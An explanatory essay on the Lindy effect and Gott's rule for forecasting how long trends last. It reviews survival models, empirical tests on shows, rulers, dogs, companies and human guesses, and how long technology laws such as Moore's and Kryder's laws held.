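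Taleb explains the Lindy effect by saying that some things get stronger because they gain from shocks and stresses. An institution might learn from each crisis it survives. A growth trend could also strengthen if its success attracted more money and engineers. Ord accepts that strengthening can cause the Lindy effect, but his calculations imply that the effect is not evidence of strengthening.

Chance fluctuations are another possible cause. *Lindy as a Distance from an Absorbing Barrier* (Taleb, 2024) models a thing's robustness as a random walk that is equally likely to go up or down and ends if it reaches a barrier. Things that have lasted a long time have probably drifted away from the barrier, so they tend to take longer to reach it. Once the starting point no longer matters much, alpha is 1/2 and the median remaining lifetime is three times the age. A seven-year-old trend would then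 have an 80% chance of lasting four more years and a 64% chance of lasting ten more. These results depend on the walk having no overall direction. If robustness tends to decline, even slightly, long lifetimes eventually become exponentially rare.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Mechanisms that produce the same survival function give the same forecast when the forecaster knows only the trend's age. Their forecasts differ when the forecaster learns something else about the trend. If the Lindy effect comes from a mixture of trends with different constant hazards, age no longer improves the forecast once the forecaster knows which kind of trend this is. Age still matters if individual trends become more durable as they get older.

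Ord suggests that repeated experiments on a single object could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could do this with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, by running them on the same task many times. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how often agents complete tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that the chance of failure per unit of task time falls as an agent works through a task. He relied on fitted curves with a shape parameter of about 0.6, where 1 means a constant hazard and lower values mean a falling one.

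*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that these curves can't support the conclusion. Each task in the data has only one length, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a mixture of constant hazards could produce the same decline. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted shape parameter was 0.53.

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. If tasks of a given length are equally hard, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is the square of the chance for one run. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, the chance that both runs succeed equals the chance for one run. Zhao used this difference to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard within tasks. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested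 a rising hazard.

That finding depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption on a chain of arithmetic problems. The language model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. This result makes the evidence for a rising hazard much weaker, though it doesn't restore the case for a falling one.

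Nobody can repeat a growth trend's run. Its age may be good evidence that it is sturdy, but we can't tell from its age whether it was sturdy from the start or became so.

### When the effect fades

In the unknown-hazard model, the Lindy effect depends on the possibility that the hazard, k, is very close to zero. Suppose the forecaster is sure that no trend of this kind has a hazard below 5% a year, but cannot set a useful upper limit. The estimated hazard is then about 5% plus 1/*a*. The 5% minimum lowers a seven-year-old trend's chance of lasting four more years from 64% to 52%. The difference is far greater for a hundred-year-old trend. Gott's rule would give it a median remaining lifetime of 100 years, but with a hazard of at least 5% a year the median cannot exceed 14 years.

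The effect also disappears if the hazard rises exponentially. Ord thinks this may be why human lifetimes don't show it, since the death rate rises exponentially in later life. Suppose a forecaster knows that a trend's hazard doubles every three years but has no idea how high the hazard was at the start. Surviving to an old age is still evidence of a low starting hazard, but the doubling eventually offsets this. As the trend ages, its median remaining lifetime levels off at three years, the time the hazard takes to double.

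The hazard rate of a growth trend that needs exponentially growing inputs could rise in this way as the inputs run short. The trend's age would then be much weaker evidence that it will continue.

### Adding past cases

A forecaster who knows how long similar trends lasted can use them to estimate the hazard rate. Suppose that n past trends ended over a total of B years of observation. Starting from Sevilla and Erdil's 1/k prior, the record gives a Gamma distribution for the hazard rate, with a density proportional to

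k^(n−1) × e^(−Bk)

The current trend has survived for *a* years, which multiplies this by e^(−*a*k). The only change is that B becomes B + *a*. Dorsch (2026), in *The Lindy Effect*, calls this the "just add the age" trick. Averaging the chance of survival over the updated distribution gives

P(remaining lifetime ≥ t) = ((B + *a*)/(B + *a* + t))^n

Gott's rule is the special case in which n is 1 and B is 0.

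As an invented example, take five past trends that lasted 6, 12, 17, 25 and 40 years. Here n is 5 and B is 100. A seven-year-old trend of the same kind has a (107/111)^5, or 83%, chance of lasting four more years, compared with 64% under Gott's rule. Further ahead, the order reverses:

| Further years | With the five past trends | Gott's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 83% | 64% |
| 10 | 64% | 41% |
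| 40 | 20% | 15% |
| 100 | 4% | 7% |

The past cases supply the time scale that Gott's rule lacks. They make the trend less likely either to end early or to last for a century.

With a record like this, the current trend's age has little effect on the forecast. The chance of lasting four more years would be 82% at age 1 and 85% at age 20. *The Median Residual Lifetime* shows that under this kind of distribution, the median remaining lifetime rises in a straight line with age. In the invented example, it is 16 years at age 7, and each further year of survival adds only about eight weeks, compared with a full year under Gott's rule.

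The calculation should also include trends that are still in progress. They add years to B without adding to n, so leaving them out makes the forecast too pessimistic. If the forecaster also knew of two unfinished trends that had each lasted 15 years, the chance would rise from 83% to 87%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using n + 1 instead of n as the exponent if the forecaster fixed the period of observation in advance. With the original five trends, that would lower the chance from 83% to 80%.

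An estimate based on a short record of events can be worse than one based only on the time since the last event. In 2022, Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or above before 2030. The last one had been seven years earlier, and that alone gave a 48% chance. Including the earthquakes of 2010 and 2014 lowered the estimate to 38%. A record of 14 earthquakes going back to 1906 gave 44%, which is closer to the first estimate than the second.

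The formula assumes that the past trends and the current one all have the same constant hazard. If hazards differ between trends, age matters more than the formula implies, because the current trend's survival is also evidence that it is one of the low-hazard ones. The choice of past trends matters even more. If the five past trends had lasted 30 years in total instead of 100, the chance of four more years would be 60%, slightly below the figure from Gott's rule.

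## Tests on plays, rulers, dogs and companies

Gott began testing his rule on real lifetimes on 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published it. He found 44 plays and musicals in *The New Yorker* that were running on and off Broadway, and phoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. In 1997 he reported that 36 had closed, and his 2007 paper raised the count to 40. An article quoted in a MetaFilter discussion, *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), reports that 42 had closed by 2016 and two were still open. All 42 closed within the rule's 95% interval.

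Gott gives the figures for five of the shows. His test used only the 95% interval, but the same figures can be checked against the narrower 50% interval, which runs from a third of the age to three times the age:

| Show | Age on 27 May 1993 (days) | Further run (days) | 95% interval (days) | Inside the 50% interval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Marisol* | 7 | 10 | 0.2 to 273 | yes |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 | 765 | 0.6 to 936 | no |
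| *Oleanna* | 226 | 234 | 6 to 8,814 | yes |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 | 2,803 | 20 to 30,303 | no |
| *Cats* | 3,885 | 2,663 | 100 to 151,515 | yes |

The 95% interval is easy to hit because its upper limit is 1,521 (39 × 39) times its lower limit. For *Cats*, it ran from about three months to 415 years. A show misses the interval only if the observer looks during the first or last fortieth of the run. Sober (2003), in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, compares this to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses give between 1% and 99% heads, a test that a badly biased coin will also pass.

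Sober also reports a more demanding test, by an anonymous referee, of the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002. The referee divided each run into twentieths and counted how many shows were in each twentieth on 27 May 1993. Nine shows were in the first quarter of their runs, 18 in the middle half and 11 in the last quarter. A random date would give 9.5, 19 and 9.5 on average, so the 50% interval was right about as often as it should be.

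Sober therefore suggests that Broadway shows may have longer left to run the longer they have already run. He concedes too much, because the count pools shows of all ages. If shows open at a fairly steady rate, predictions for a sample taken regardless of age must be roughly calibrated whatever the shows' lifetimes, as with the prisoner's timer.

Even for shows of a single age, the 95% interval can succeed when age is useless as evidence. Suppose that shows closed at a constant rate and ran for 400 days on average:

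| Age of show (days) | Chance that the 95% interval is right | Chance of running as long again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 98% | 90% |
| 400 | 97% | 37% |
| 800 | 95% | 14% |

Gott's rule gives every show a 50% chance of running as long again. This is badly wrong for the youngest and oldest shows, yet the 95% interval would rarely miss. Testing the rule as a forecast would therefore require sorting the shows by age and counting how many in each group ran as long again. The two oldest of Gott's five examples ran longest afterwards, but he picked all five as notable cases, so they are only weak evidence.

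### Rulers and ruling parties

Gott's largest test covers the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. By July 2003, the 95% interval had been right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. That is a success rate of 94.55%, assuming that nobody still in office stays past the age of 100. The 17 misses are very close to the 16 or so that the rule implies.

The individual forecasts are less impressive than the total. Queen Elizabeth II had reigned for 41 years, and the interval for the rest of her reign ran from about one year to about 1,600. The Democrats had controlled the US House of Representatives for 38 years, and the interval for their remaining time in control ran from about one year to about 1,500. They lost the House 586 days later, within the interval, so Gott counts the forecast as a success. Anyone who had expected them to hold it for another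 38 years would have been wrong by more than 36 years.

Gott also calculates that the interval would succeed for 96% of the people alive on that date, which he takes as further confirmation. But after childhood, people's risk of dying rises with age, which is the reverse of the Lindy effect. If the interval does equally well for people, its success with rulers can't be evidence that rulers who have lasted longer will last longer still.

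A study Gott cites, Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle's *Of Time and Power* (1991), provides better evidence for that. They analysed 2,256 leaders and found that the time a leader had already spent in power was a more reliable predictor of how much longer they would stay than any other variable examined. The study compares leaders who had been in power for different lengths of time, as a test of the Lindy effect should. It doesn't show that individual leaders become more secure, since a sample that mixes short-lived governments with entrenched dictatorships would give the same result.

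### The dog bet

Caves wanted a test on things of known age. In late 1999 he emailed his physics department at the University of New Mexico to ask about pet dogs, and compiled a list of 24 with their names, breeds and dates of birth. He had the list notarised and put it in his personnel file. Six of the dogs were more than ten years old. For each of these, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its current age, at odds of 2:1 in Gott's favour.

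Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of doubling its age, so Gott should have expected to win $500 per bet on average, or $3,000 across all six. His chance of losing money overall would have been 7 in 64, or 11%. Caves reports that Gott refused, saying "I don't do bets". When Caves contacted the owners in May and June 2008, all six dogs had died, so Caves would have won $6,000. If the rule had been right about these dogs, the chance of all six failing to double their age would have been 1 in 64.

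In 2007 Gott expanded on his reply that the rule applies to a dog picked at random. He wrote that the youngest and oldest dogs are "special by definition", so nobody should apply the rule to them alone. He had checked on the dogs in April 2000 and found all 24 alive, so each had already passed the lower limit of its 95% interval. Unless a dog broke the longevity record of 29.4 years, only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits. He therefore expected a final success rate between 92% and 100%.

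Both men were probably right about their own test, but a forecaster nearly always knows the age, since the rule needs it as an input. Gott says the rule should work for "your dog" because your dog is unlikely to be special, but an owner who knows that the dog is 13 also knows that it is old for a dog. Similarly, someone who asks about a growth trend because it has held for an unusually long time already knows that it is old for a trend.

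Caves makes a similar point about baseball. In 1996 Gott predicted, with 95% confidence, that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win again between 1998 and 5077. They won in 2005. Gott's rule had given them a 10% chance of winning by then, whereas treating all 30 teams as equally good would have given 26%. In 2008 Caves turned to the Chicago Cubs, who had last won in 1908. Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of waiting at least 99 more years, compared with 3.5% if all teams were equally good. The Cubs won in 2016.

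The rule can also underestimate how long young things will last. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) offered readers several bets against it, one of them on the World Wide Web. The Web was then about 15 years old, so the rule gave it less than an even chance of surviving until around 2025. It is still in use. The results for the dogs and the Web fit the idea that each kind of thing has its own time scale, which would make the rule overestimate how much longer old things will last and underestimate it for young ones. But Caves and Crooked Timber chose cases they expected the rule to get wrong, so their successes don't show how often it is wrong in general.

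### Companies, species and animals

Lifetime records that cover a whole population avoid this problem. In the best-known study of companies, *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009. They found a roughly constant hazard rate, with a half-life of about a decade in every business sector. A listed company therefore has about an even chance of surviving another ten years, whether it has been listed for two years or fifty. Gott's rule would give it a 17% chance after two years and an 83% chance after fifty.

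Those errors are large and in the same directions as for the Web and the dogs. Many of the companies disappeared through mergers and takeovers rather than failure, so the result is about how long a firm remains a separate listed company. A brand or product line could easily outlast the company.

Extinction records show a similar pattern. Sober cites evidence assembled by the biologist Leigh Van Valen in 1973 that, within a given group of organisms, a genus or family's chance of extinction doesn't depend on how long it has existed. Sober admits that this evidence concerns genera and families rather than species. But Gott himself uses a constant risk of extinction for mammal species, with a mean lifetime of 2 million years. For *Homo sapiens*, this gives a 95% range of 50,000 to 7.4 million more years, while his rule gives 5,100 to 7.8 million. Gott finds the similarity sobering. The lower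 limits differ by a factor of ten, and the upper limits nearly agree because humanity's age happens to be about a tenth of the average mammal species' lifetime.

Ecologists distinguish three types of survivorship curve for individual animals. Humans and many large mammals have low death rates until late in life, so their hazard rises with age. Some birds have a nearly constant hazard as adults. Oysters and many fish die in enormous numbers when young, and the few that survive this stage can expect to live much longer, which is a Lindy effect in the early part of life. Knowing that something is an animal is therefore not enough to predict whether its hazard rises or falls with age. Ord notes that when the record is as large as a human life table, learning that one more person has survived to a given age barely changes the estimated hazard.

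The evidence here on technologies in use comes from single cases rather than a comparable census. The forum post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests the rule on the roofed carts from which swimmers entered the sea from about 1735 to the early 1920s. For each year of that period, the post forecasts the bathing machine's total lifespan by assuming that it is halfway through its life. It counts a forecast as correct if it is within 25% of the true lifespan. Only the forecasts made between 1805 and 1851, about a quarter of the total, are correct.

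The post concludes that the Lindy effect is usually wrong, but anything with a beginning and an end would get the same score in its test. Doubling a thing's age gives an estimate within 25% of its full lifespan only when it is between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through its life, which is a quarter of any life. This failure, like Gott's success on Broadway, doesn't depend on how the hazard changes with age. A useful study would need the lifetimes of many technologies, including forgotten ones.

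### What people guess from a single number

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, studied whether people treat different kinds of lifetime differently. They gave short questionnaires to two groups of undergraduates, of 208 and 142. Each question gave a current value, such as 35 minutes for a cake in the oven or line 5 for a friend's favourite line of a poem, and asked for the eventual total. Each student answered one question in each of five domains, and the current value varied from student to student.

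The researchers compared the median answers with a Bayesian forecast. It uses the same likelihood as Buch's derivation of Gott's rule, but takes its prior from real records, such as the box-office takings of 5,302 films and the terms of 2,150 members of the US House of Representatives. The best forecast then depends on the shape of the records:

| Domain | Shape of the records | Best forecast of the total | Students' answers |
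| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film takings, poem lengths | Power law | Multiply the current value (by about 1.5 for films) | Close to the forecast |
| Life spans, film running times | Bell curve | A typical total, then slightly more than the current value | Close to the forecast |
| Terms of US representatives | Erlang distribution | Add a constant | Close to the forecast |
| Pharaohs' reigns | Erlang distribution | Add about 6.5 years | Too high |
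| Baking times for cakes | Irregular | No simple rule | Close to the forecast |

The students multiplied the current value when predicting film grosses and the lengths of poems, but relied on a typical value for lifespans and film running times. Told that a film had taken $6 million, they should have guessed about $9 million, and for $40 million about $60 million. Nobody would multiply ages by 1.5 in this way, because it would predict that a ten-year-old girl will die at 15 and a 75-year-old man at 112. Gott's prior implies doubling the current value in every domain, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum rejected it as an account of how people guess.

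Forecasts can go wrong when the reference class is unfamiliar, as happened with the pharaohs. A separate group of 35 students thought that a typical reign lasted 30 years, much longer than the records indicate. With that figure, the model adds about 12 years to the current reign instead of 6.5, which fits the original answers well. The students seem to have understood what kind of distribution reigns follow but misjudged the time scale, perhaps because they were thinking of modern monarchs.

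There is no sign of the Lindy effect among members of the House. In the Erlang distribution that the researchers fitted to the House records, the hazard rate rises at first and then levels off. Longer-serving leaders may still be safer when one compares rulers across the world.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) questioned what the match between students and records proved, because it appeared only after averaging over many people. They could reproduce it by assuming that each person remembers just two cases and answers with the smallest one that exceeds the current value. If neither does, the person adds a fixed proportion to the current value. On this account, the averaged answers can reflect the distribution even though no individual knows it.

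*The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) tested this by questioning the same people repeatedly. Each new question used a current value drawn at random from between zero and the total the person had just predicted. If people apply Bayes's theorem, their answers should eventually reproduce their prior, whatever value they started from. The results supported this and were inconsistent with the two-case model. Later experiments in *Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2011) ruled out some other simple shortcuts.

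A more damaging criticism concerns the assumption that questions arrive at random points. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) found that people's favourite lines of poetry in an online collection are generally the first or last of a poem, with last lines about twice as common as first ones. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million in three days, so nobody heard that it had taken only $10 million so far. Marcus and Davis argue that realistic assumptions would lower the best forecast for films, making the students' guesses too high.

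The multiple of 1.5 for films assumes that the questioner picks a film at random and then a random point in its takings. If every dollar taken by every film were equally likely to prompt the question, high-earning films would come up more often, as long-lived things do in Caves's population. The multiple would then be about 2.7, and the prediction for a film at $40 million would be more than $100 million. The students may well have had sensible beliefs about films, but "optimal" is too strong a word for their predictions when the best prediction depends so much on how the question is assumed to arise.

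Marcus and Davis also object to plotting the predicted total instead of the remainder. If someone quotes line 32 of a poem, the poem must have at least 32 lines, and including those lines makes the predictions look better than they are. When Marcus and Davis plotted only the lines still to come, the model still had some predictive value but fitted the answers visibly less well. Forecasts of growth trends can mislead in the same way. A prediction that a 40-year-old trend will last 45 years in total looks accurate if the trend lasts 50, but it gave the trend five more years when it had ten.

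### Why growth rates need their own records

Like the records of printed books, those of shows, rulers and companies measure survival, which doesn't require steady growth. *Cats* had more than seven years left to run in 1993, but we can't infer from that whether its takings were rising or falling. A long record of survival could even include several trend breaks.

The lifetime records also give no general rule that could be applied to growth trends. The hazard is roughly constant for listed companies, rises for old dogs, and seems to fall for the world's political leaders taken together. To explain the species data, Sober imagines bears that need longer fur as their climate cools. Their chances of survival improve with time if their fur lengthens faster than the climate cools, and worsen if it lengthens more slowly. Van Valen conjectured that most species just about keep up with such changes,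 which would leave their hazard constant. The hazard for a growth trend may similarly depend on whether its inputs grow faster than the difficulty of each further doubling.

A researcher who had start and end dates for a full set of growth trends could compare how often young and old trends went on to last at least as long again. Famous trends are a poor substitute because people seldom name a trend until it has held for some years.

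## How long named technology laws have lasted

A few long growth trends have become known as "laws". They are too famous to be a fair sample, but they are easy to date, because records show when the data begin, when someone published the trend and when its growth rate changed. The table covers five trends in computing and the speed record for aircraft.

| Trend | What grew | First data | Published | Trend break | Main cause of the break |
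| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore's law (original form) | Components on a chip, doubling every year | 1959 | 1965 | 1975: doubling time rose to about two years | No wasted space left on the chip |
| Dennard scaling | Transistors per unit of area, at constant power | None (a design rule) | 1974 | 2000 to 2007: voltages almost stopped falling | Leaking current |
| Clock speed | Processor cycles per second | 1971 | No single date | 2000 to 2007: growth almost stopped | Heat |
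| Kryder's law | Bits per square inch of hard disk | 1956 | 2005 | About 2010: growth fell from about 40% a year to 14%, then to almost nothing | Physics of magnetic recording |
| Koomey's law | Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1946 | 2011 | 2000: doubling time rose from 1.6 to 2.6 years | Voltages no longer falling |
| Airspeed record | Speed of the fastest aircraft | 1903 | 1953 | 1956: growth sped up; 1976: last record | Too little demand for faster aircraft |

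### Moore's law as a test

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of the chip industry. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked at the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 and had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for this rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History*, his trend line ran through only five data points, the earliest of which was a single transistor from 1959.

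The trend was therefore six years old. Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of ending 2 to 18 years later, between 1967 and 1983, and a 38% chance of lasting the ten more years that Moore expected.

The annual doubling of components per chip that Gordon Moore described in 1965 lasted almost exactly ten more years. In his 1975 speech *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore reported that the doubling had held since 1959 and would soon slow down. He attributed a factor of 20 in the 65,000-fold growth to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips, charge-coupled devices, already packed their components almost edge to edge, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Without that source of growth,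 he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

Moore used the rival method, reasoning from causes, and predicted the direction and approximate size of the break, though his timing was less accurate. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explains that he postponed the slowdown by five years because he knew Intel had larger charge-coupled memories on the way. They never reached the market, because alpha particles from the packaging corrupted the stored data, and growth slowed at once. Moore also found that he should have trusted his own calculation that larger chips and finer lines had together produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, which matched the next two decades better than the two years he had announced.

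Gott's rule passes this test if the trend is annual doubling. But "Moore's law" usually means the looser claim that the number of transistors on a chip keeps growing exponentially. The Computer History Museum's *2015*, a page marking the law's fiftieth anniversary, puts the growth at 41% a year from 1971, when the largest processor had 2,300 transistors, to 2015, when the largest had 8 billion. The looser law was also six years old in 1965, so its 50% interval also ended in 1983, but the law still held 32 years later, in 2015. Under Gott's rule, the chance of its lasting that long was 11%.

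Moving the start date changes the forecast too. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, describes how the futurist Ray Kurzweil traced exponential growth in calculations per second per $1,000 back to the mechanical machines of 1900. A forecaster in 1965 could have chosen any of these versions:

| The trend as stated in 1965 | Start | Age | 50% interval for the break | Outcome |
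| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components per chip double every year | 1959 (first transistor of this type) | 6 | 1967 to 1983 | Slowed in 1975: inside |
| Components per chip double every year | 1961 (first integrated circuits) | 4 | 1966 to 1977 | Slowed in 1975: inside |
| Components per chip grow exponentially | 1959 | 6 | 1967 to 1983 | Still growing in 2015: outside |
| Computing per dollar grows exponentially | 1900 | 65 | 1987 to 2160 | Still growing in 2009: undecided |

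The forecast also depends on when it is made. By 1975 the looser law was 16 years old, and the 50% interval for when it would break had moved to 1980–2023.

Whether that forecast succeeded depends on how one measures chips. *Moore's Law, past and future*, by Soft Machines, estimates the smallest area a transistor can occupy. By this measure, the number of transistors that could fit in a given area doubled every 2.2 years until 2002, grew a little more slowly until 2009, and has grown markedly more slowly since 2020. That would put the break inside the forecast interval, three years before its end. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) uses the average density of real chips and finds a marked slowdown from 2000, which is also inside the interval. But *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, which draws on a database of 790 processors, found that the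 smallest features on chips had been shrinking faster since the early 2000s, because manufacturers had moved to a new process every two years instead of every two to three. This is compatible with slower growth in density, because the average transistor had begun to take up more of those smallest features.

### Three laws that broke together

Dennard scaling began in 1974, when Robert Dennard and his co-authors published a recipe for shrinking transistors. If a manufacturer reduces a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each can switch 1.4 times as often, so there are about 2.7 times as many switches per second. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains that the chip gets no hotter because each switch uses about 2.7 times less energy. That energy is proportional to the capacitance,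 which falls by a factor of 1.4, and to the square of the voltage, which falls by a factor of 2.

Chipmakers did not follow the recipe exactly. They kept voltages at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems, then began to lower them. In 2005, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that voltages had again almost stopped falling. Lower voltages require transistors that turn on more easily, but making them easier to turn on exponentially increases the current they leak when off.

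Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, stopped growing for a related reason. Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971, and by 2000 processors had reached about 2 gigahertz, a doubling roughly every two and a half years. Danowitz and colleagues calculate that faster transistors alone would have taken processors to only about 500 megahertz. Designers got the rest largely by dividing the work into more, shorter steps, which used more power. Between 1985 and 2005, power per unit of chip area rose more than 32-fold. Even shorter steps were possible, but they wasted too much energy, so designers turned to doing more work in each cycle.

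Sources give different dates for the end of these trends. Danowitz and colleagues date the stagnation of clock speed to 2000, while The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of both trends to 2007. That year, manufacturers had to redesign the insulating layer in each transistor because it leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

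Koomey's law describes the energy efficiency of computing. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. They fully expected the improvements to continue. The trend was 65 years old by 2011, so Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 22 to 195 years.

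The trend in the energy efficiency of computing had already broken in 2000, but the 2011 paper did not examine the years after that in detail. Koomey went back to the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000, which he attributes to the end of Dennard scaling. Over a decade, the slowdown reduces the improvement from 100-fold to 16-fold, as he and Samuel Naffziger wrote in Electronic Design. The original analysis had fitted one line to 63 years of data, and only the last nine were slow, so they barely affected the average.

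The longer a trend's record, the easier it is to miss a recent break, and a forecaster who misses it will greatly overestimate the trend's age. Counted from 2000, the trend in computing efficiency was 11 years old in 2011, and the 50% interval for its end ran from 2015 to 2044. That forecast has held up so far. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient supercomputer managed 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 and 65.39 billion in 2023, a doubling about every two and a half years. The pace may not last much longer, since *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the trend as flattening as chips approach the lowest energy per operation that current transistors allow.

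### Hard disks

IBM's first disk drive stored 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956. By 2005, when the Scientific American article *Kryder's Law* named the trend after the engineer Mark Kryder, the figure was 100 billion. Density had grown by an average of 44% a year for 49 years. Under Gott's rule, the trend then had a 50% chance of lasting between 16 and 147 more years.

It lasted about five. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, a 2017 presentation by the IBM researchers Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, put growth over the previous eight years at 14% a year and found that it was still slowing. According to Tom's Hardware's *As HDDs gain capacity their areal density barely growth*, density reached a trillion bits per square inch in 2014 and was only about 10% higher several years later. Lantz (2024), in *Future of Tape*, says that the scaling of hard disks "has stagnated". Some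 people had relied on the trend. In a talk reported by The Register (2014), the storage specialist David Rosenthal said that almost everyone had believed long-term storage was effectively free, since anyone who could afford to keep data for a few years could afford to keep it forever.

Kryder was wrong when he told The Technium that flash memory would reach a limit well before hard disks did. Fontana and colleagues found flash density growing at 33% a year with no sign of slowing.

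The disk trend was not very steady even before it broke. StorageNewsletter reports that growth was about 25% a year for two decades, then rose to 60% when a new kind of read head arrived. The Technium also gives a commercial reason. IBM owned the patents and could make high profits at 25% a year, but it raised its target to 60% in about 1990, after smaller competitors began improving faster. By the late 1990s, growth exceeded 100% a year. Growth averaged 41% a year from 1956 to 2014, the same as for Moore's law, but there were at least two upward breaks in that period. If the trend is dated from 1991 instead, it was 14 years old in 2005, and the break around 2010 falls almost exactly on the lower limit of the 50% interval.

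### The airspeed record

In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest air vehicles since the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. The record had passed 1,000 km/h in 1947 and reached 1,215 km/h in 1953. The Technium quotes the writer Damien Broderick, who says the planners concluded that if the curve continued, vehicles would reach orbital speed within four years and could reach the Moon soon afterwards. Most enthusiasts didn't expect a Moon landing before 2000. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and astronauts landed on the Moon 12 years later.

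Ordinary exponential growth would not have led to this forecast. The record rose from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, doubling about every 11 years. At that rate it would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, in about 2003. The planners presumably assumed that the growth rate itself would keep rising, and Broderick mentions "curves and metacurves". Their success is therefore weak evidence for extending a steady trend, and we don't know how many similar curves from the 1950s were wrong.

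The forecast also succeeded only because it included rockets. The aircraft speed record has stood since July 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 flew at about 3,530 km/h. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* credits ramjets with the last stage of progress, but the SR-71's engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed, when they sent some of the air around the engine core. The essay argues more convincingly that the trend ended because this type of engine was near its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one.

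The aircraft speed record was 50 years old in 1953, so Gott's rule gave a 50% interval from 1970 to 2103. Record-breaking ended in 1976, inside that interval. But AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds that the record rose by an average of 26 km/h a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 set a new record, and by 208 km/h a year afterwards. If a lasting acceleration counts as a trend break, the trend lasted only three years after 1953 and the forecast failed.

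### How Gott's rule scores

Four of the six trends have a publication date at which someone could have applied the rule:

| Trend | Forecast made in | Age | 50% interval for the break | Break | Inside? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual doubling of components | 1965 | 6 | 1967 to 1983 | 1975 | yes |
| Airspeed record | 1953 | 50 | 1970 to 2103 | 1956 (faster) or 1976 (stopped) | no or yes |
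| Disk density | 2005 | 49 | 2021 to 2152 | about 2010 | no |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 2011 | 65 | 2033 to 2206 | 2000 | no |

One or two of the four breaks fall inside the interval, when two would be expected. Even a perfectly calibrated rule would get one or none right 31% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about the rule. More interestingly, every miss came too early. The disk density trend had completed about 90% of its run when *Scientific American* named it, and the computing efficiency trend had completed all of its run when it was named. People tend to name a trend once it has an impressive record, which may be late in its life. Moore's article was an exception because he was trying to persuade customers that a new technology had a future.

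Dennard scaling and clock speed don't fit the table. Dennard's recipe was new in 1974, and a rule that multiplies a trend's age can't produce a forecast when that age is zero. Clock speed has no obvious publication date. Any forecast of its growth made between 1980 and 1992 would have succeeded, whether growth ended in 2000 or 2007, and any made before 1978 or after 1998 would have failed.

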